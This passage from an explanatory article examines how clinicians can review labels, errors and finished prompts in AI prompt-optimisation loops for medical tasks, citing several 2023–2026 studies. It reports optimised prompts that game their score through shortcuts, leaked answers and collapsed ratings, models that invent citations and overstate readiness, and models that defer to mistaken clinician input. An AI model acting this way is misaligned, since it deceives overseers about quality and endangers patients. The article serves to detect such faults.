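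If drains played no role, about 16% of false alarms would fall on images with a drain, so a share of 19% is close to ideal. Together with the gains on images from other sources, this is strong evidence that removing a named shortcut can help patients elsewhere.

It is weaker evidence that clinicians will identify the shortcut themselves. Zhao and colleagues chose this task, one of twelve, to show the value of clinical expertise. The clinician knew how hospitals treat a collapsed lung and did not have to discover the problem by inspecting a model. Researchers had already labelled drains in some of these X-rays, which suggests that the problem was familiar. Zhao and colleagues warn that even experienced clinicians can struggle to detect shortcuts, especially those that come from how a hospital takes or labels its images.

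### Three points at which to review

A clinician can review the labels before a loop runs, the errors while it runs, and the finished prompt.

| What the clinician reviews | Failures this can catch | Failures this tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Wrong or doubtful answers for individual patients | A poor choice of label, and cues that predict correct labels |
| Errors during the loop | Doubtful labels, misread notes, bad explanations of a mistake | Shortcuts that give the right answer |
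| Finished prompt | Stated shortcuts, patient details, false medical claims | The executor model's own habits, and shortcuts worded as clinical findings |

None of the three would reveal a lucky winning score, which only a test set can correct.

An optimisation loop normally shows reviewers only the clinical notes that a candidate prompt or rule got wrong. If the candidate relies on a note's tone and still gets the answer right, nobody reviews that note. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of correct answers, together with the evidence the model cites for them.

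Label review can be misleading if it covers only the cases where the system and the original reviewers disagreed, as the re-review at Mass General Brigham did. Its corrections can only raise the system's score, because the experts never see the cases where the system and the original reviewers made the same mistake. Also reviewing a random sample of agreements would fix this.

Checking labels one by one cannot show that a team has chosen the wrong thing to predict. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, cost would have been the wrong label for patients' health needs even if every recorded cost had been correct.

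### Reviewing errors during the loop

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How can a human-in-the-loop feedback mechanism improve the accuracy and reliability* (2026), Meijer tested a human reviewer in place of the model that Cagan and colleagues used to guide their loop. Gemini 2.5 Flash read discharge summaries and named the main diagnosis. The label was the diagnosis listed first in the hospital's billing record. In each of three rounds, Meijer checked 50 new charts and wrote a few sentences about every error, citing evidence in the note and suggesting how to improve the prompt. A language model turned these comments into proposed prompt changes, which Meijer approved or rejected.

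Accuracy went from 0.62 to 0.64 and then to 0.78. Meijer calls this only a potential improvement, because the charts changed each time and a difference between two rounds of 50 charts is uncertain by about 17 points in either direction. The types of error give a further reason for caution. Meijer marked an error as ambiguous if the label was itself wrong, vague or a product of billing rules. Subtracting those cases from the total gives this breakdown:

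| Round | Correct | Wrong, ambiguous label | Wrong, other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 32 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 39 | 1 | 10 |

The last round had eight more correct answers than the first, with six fewer ambiguous labels and two fewer other errors. The prompt may have improved a little, but most of the rise seems to come from a batch of charts with clearer labels, or from a change in how Meijer judged them.

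Meijer also ran the loop on the same charts with a language model as the reviewer. This version scored 0.68, 0.78 and 0.76 over the three rounds, and its final score differed from the human-reviewed version's by one chart. In the first round, both versions used the same prompt on the same charts, so most of the gap between 0.62 with the human reviewer and 0.68 with the model must come from how strictly each reviewer judged the answers. The comparison gives no evidence that human comments led to a better prompt than automatic ones.

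The review was more useful for finding bad labels. Meijer marked 15 of the 150 charts as ambiguous, and the loop did not use them when revising the prompt. Without this step, the loop would have adjusted the prompt to fit billing quirks.

Some quirks of the data may still have got through review. In one case the model answered "Clostridioides difficile infection", a bowel infection, and the billing record listed acute kidney failure. Meijer counted this among several errors in which the model had named a contributing condition instead of the main one. The prompt then gained an instruction not to return "a contributing cause of the principal diagnosis". But severe diarrhoea from the infection can cause kidney failure, and a clinician might well have defended the infection as the main diagnosis. Meijer is a computer scientist and could see the label when writing the comments. People easily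 find reasons for an answer they already know, so clinicians should read the note and write down their own answer before they see the label.

An optimiser model may also accept a reviewer's mistakes. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published diagnostic cases, giving each model the case alone or with a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. When the clinician's reasoning was sound, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often, though they may have copied it from the clinician's list.

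These models diagnosed patients and did not rewrite prompts. An optimiser model may react the same way to a confident but mistaken comment, and the mistake would then become a rule for every later patient. Lopez and colleagues found that explicitly stating the clinician's uncertainty recovered the lost accuracy in the three models they tested this on. Reviewers of an optimisation loop could likewise record how sure they are of each comment.

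### Reading the answers and the prompt

The clearest case of an expert finding faults not reflected in the score comes from outside medicine. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) optimised a prompt for rating how scientists regard a family of mathematical models of the mind. Some scientists treat these models as descriptions of what the brain does, and others treat them as useful tools. Three language models placed each quotation in one of seven bands and then gave it a number within that band. The score used for optimisation measured how well these ratings agreed with one expert's.

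An earlier prompt scored higher on held-out quotations than the final one (0.81 against 0.76), but 99% of its ratings were at the exact middle of a band, so the models had practically stopped using the finer scale. The expert also noticed that earlier prompts revealed part of the answer by naming one band as the default and including rough frequencies that matched what the researchers expected to find. Removing this information lowered the score by about 0.04.

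Both faults had raised the score, even on quotations the loop had not used to write the prompt. The expert found them by inspecting samples of the models' ratings and reading the prompt for circular clues. An expert who read only the prompt would probably have missed the ratings at the middle of each band, because that pattern was in the answers.

Kucuk and colleagues then turned the discovery about midpoints into an automatic check that rejected any candidate that reduced the share of non-midpoint ratings by more than 2 percentage points. The check applies to every later candidate, so the expert does not have to find the same fault again. A hospital could set a similar limit on how often answers change with tone.

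A leaked answer is harder to judge in a clinical prompt. An optimisation loop might add the line "Most patients are not readmitted, so answer no when in doubt." Many clinicians would approve it because they use base rates too. However, the line ties the prompt to one hospital's readmission rate and pushes the model towards missing cases. To judge it, clinicians would need to know where the hospital plans to use the prompt and how much a missed case matters.

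Clinicians' edits can make a prompt's output more appealing without making it more accurate. In *Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?*, Yao, Jaafar and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 optimise prompts for turning conversations between doctors and patients into sections of a clinical note. One physician and two people without medical training then edited the resulting prompts. When GPT-4 wrote the notes, the F1 score for medical concepts was 35.3 with the optimised prompts, 35.6 after the physician's edits and 32.7 after the others' edits. In 100 comparisons, the physician preferred the notes from the edited prompts 75 times and those from the unedited prompts 22 times.

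That preference is weak evidence of quality, because the physician was judging the effect of their own edits. Yao and colleagues attribute it partly to the removal of repetitive phrases, such as "None" where the conversation contained no information. The shorter notes may well be easier to read, but readers can also learn from "None" that the model considered a topic and found nothing. The models are old, and the study had only one physician. Still, the lower scores after the other two people's edits suggest that hospitals should not leave this work to staff without clinical training.

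Paukstys (2026), in *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery*, describes the largest review, covering 436 rules for a bedside monitor that would detect events such as seizures without touching the patient. Four language models proposed the rules after reading the documentation of 68 public datasets, without an optimisation loop. One curator checked each rule against criteria including support in the literature, a sensible threshold and a suitable sensor on the device. Of the 436 rules, 94 were approved for building and prospective testing, 64 were set aside, and 100 were marked as needing a clinician's approval. The others needed more testing or could serve only as background information.

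The review found invented citations and exaggerated claims that rules were ready for use. An automatic check also flagged 51 implausible thresholds among the 649 records that later became the 436 rules. Such checks are easy to run and leave the curator more time for questions that need judgement. But nobody has measured the accuracy of the approved rules on the device, so the number of bad rules the curator missed is unknown. Paukstys also founded the company that is developing the monitor.

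Rules proposed by all four models were kept about as often (93.0%) as rules proposed by only one (94.9%). This stage mainly removed duplicates, so the figures don't show whether agreement among models makes a rule more likely to be correct.

### Why readers miss bad rules

Optimisation can make prompts longer and therefore harder to review. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari report in *PrefPO* that optimised prompts can grow to up to 14.7 times their original length, with up to 34% of the text repetitive. They were promoting their own method as a way to write shorter prompts, but other studies also found growth. In Meijer's loop, the instructions grew by 63% in three rounds with human comments and by 38% with automatic ones. Detailed comments from reviewers can therefore make the final prompt harder to review.

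Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that shortens a prompt by removing parts that do not contribute to its score. The shorter prompt should make shortcuts easier for a reader to find, because a shortcut that raises the score will stay in. But the method might also delete a warning that matters for three patients in a hundred, because such a warning has very little effect on an ordinary score. A clinician should therefore see both the long and the short versions.

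The executor model's own confidence is little help in deciding which answers to check. In Meijer's study, the model gave 88% of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, but only 74% of those were correct. Checking the least confident tenth of the answers would have found about 13% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Meijer also warns that people who mostly see correct answers may lose the skill of reading critically, and recommends regularly reviewing cases without seeing the model's suggestion.

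Plausible wording is a more serious problem. A clinician may think of a good reason for a rule about repeated troponin tests and not notice that the model could be relying on a different one. Asking another language model whether the rule sounds plausible does not solve this, because its answer also depends on the wording.

Explanations do not necessarily make people more critical. In a 2023 randomised study in *JAMA* using patient vignettes, Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not help clinicians avoid the errors of biased models. Those explanations highlighted areas of chest X-rays, whereas a prompt states its rules in sentences, which are easier to dispute. Clinicians may therefore do better with prompts than this result suggests, but it is a good reason not to assume that they will spot a bad rule simply because they can see it.

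Written explanations can also mislead reviewers. In the collapsed-lung project, the coding agent wrote a guide for the model's users. It wrote that the default threshold favours specificity, which gives a sensitivity of about 60%. It then added that a missed collapsed lung is more harmful than a false alarm, which is a reason to favour sensitivity instead. Each statement sounds sensible on its own, so a busy reader could easily accept both.

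### Testing the reviewers

None of the studies described here planted a false rule in a prompt and counted how many clinicians found it. Biddulph and Carroll came closest, because they knew the exploit in each task, but a language model did the reading and deleting. Zhao and colleagues measured what happened after a clinician had named a shortcut. The expert in Kucuk and colleagues' study found two faults, but the total number of faults is unknown.

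A hospital could run such a test without patient outcome data. It would take a sound prompt, add one bad rule and ask clinicians to mark every line they would delete. Some clinicians should receive an obvious bad rule, such as one about the tone of the note, and others a disguised one, such as a rule about how often doctors ordered a test. A third group should receive the sound prompt unchanged, because a reviewer who deletes half of every prompt could delete the planted rule without recognising that it was bad.

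Even a small test would be informative. If 18 of 30 clinicians found the planted rule, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%. If two reviewers each had a 60% chance of finding the rule and their mistakes were independent, at least one would find it 84% of the time. Their mistakes would probably be correlated, because wording that persuades one clinician is likely to persuade another with the same training. Having some pairs of clinicians review the same prompt would show how much a second reader adds.
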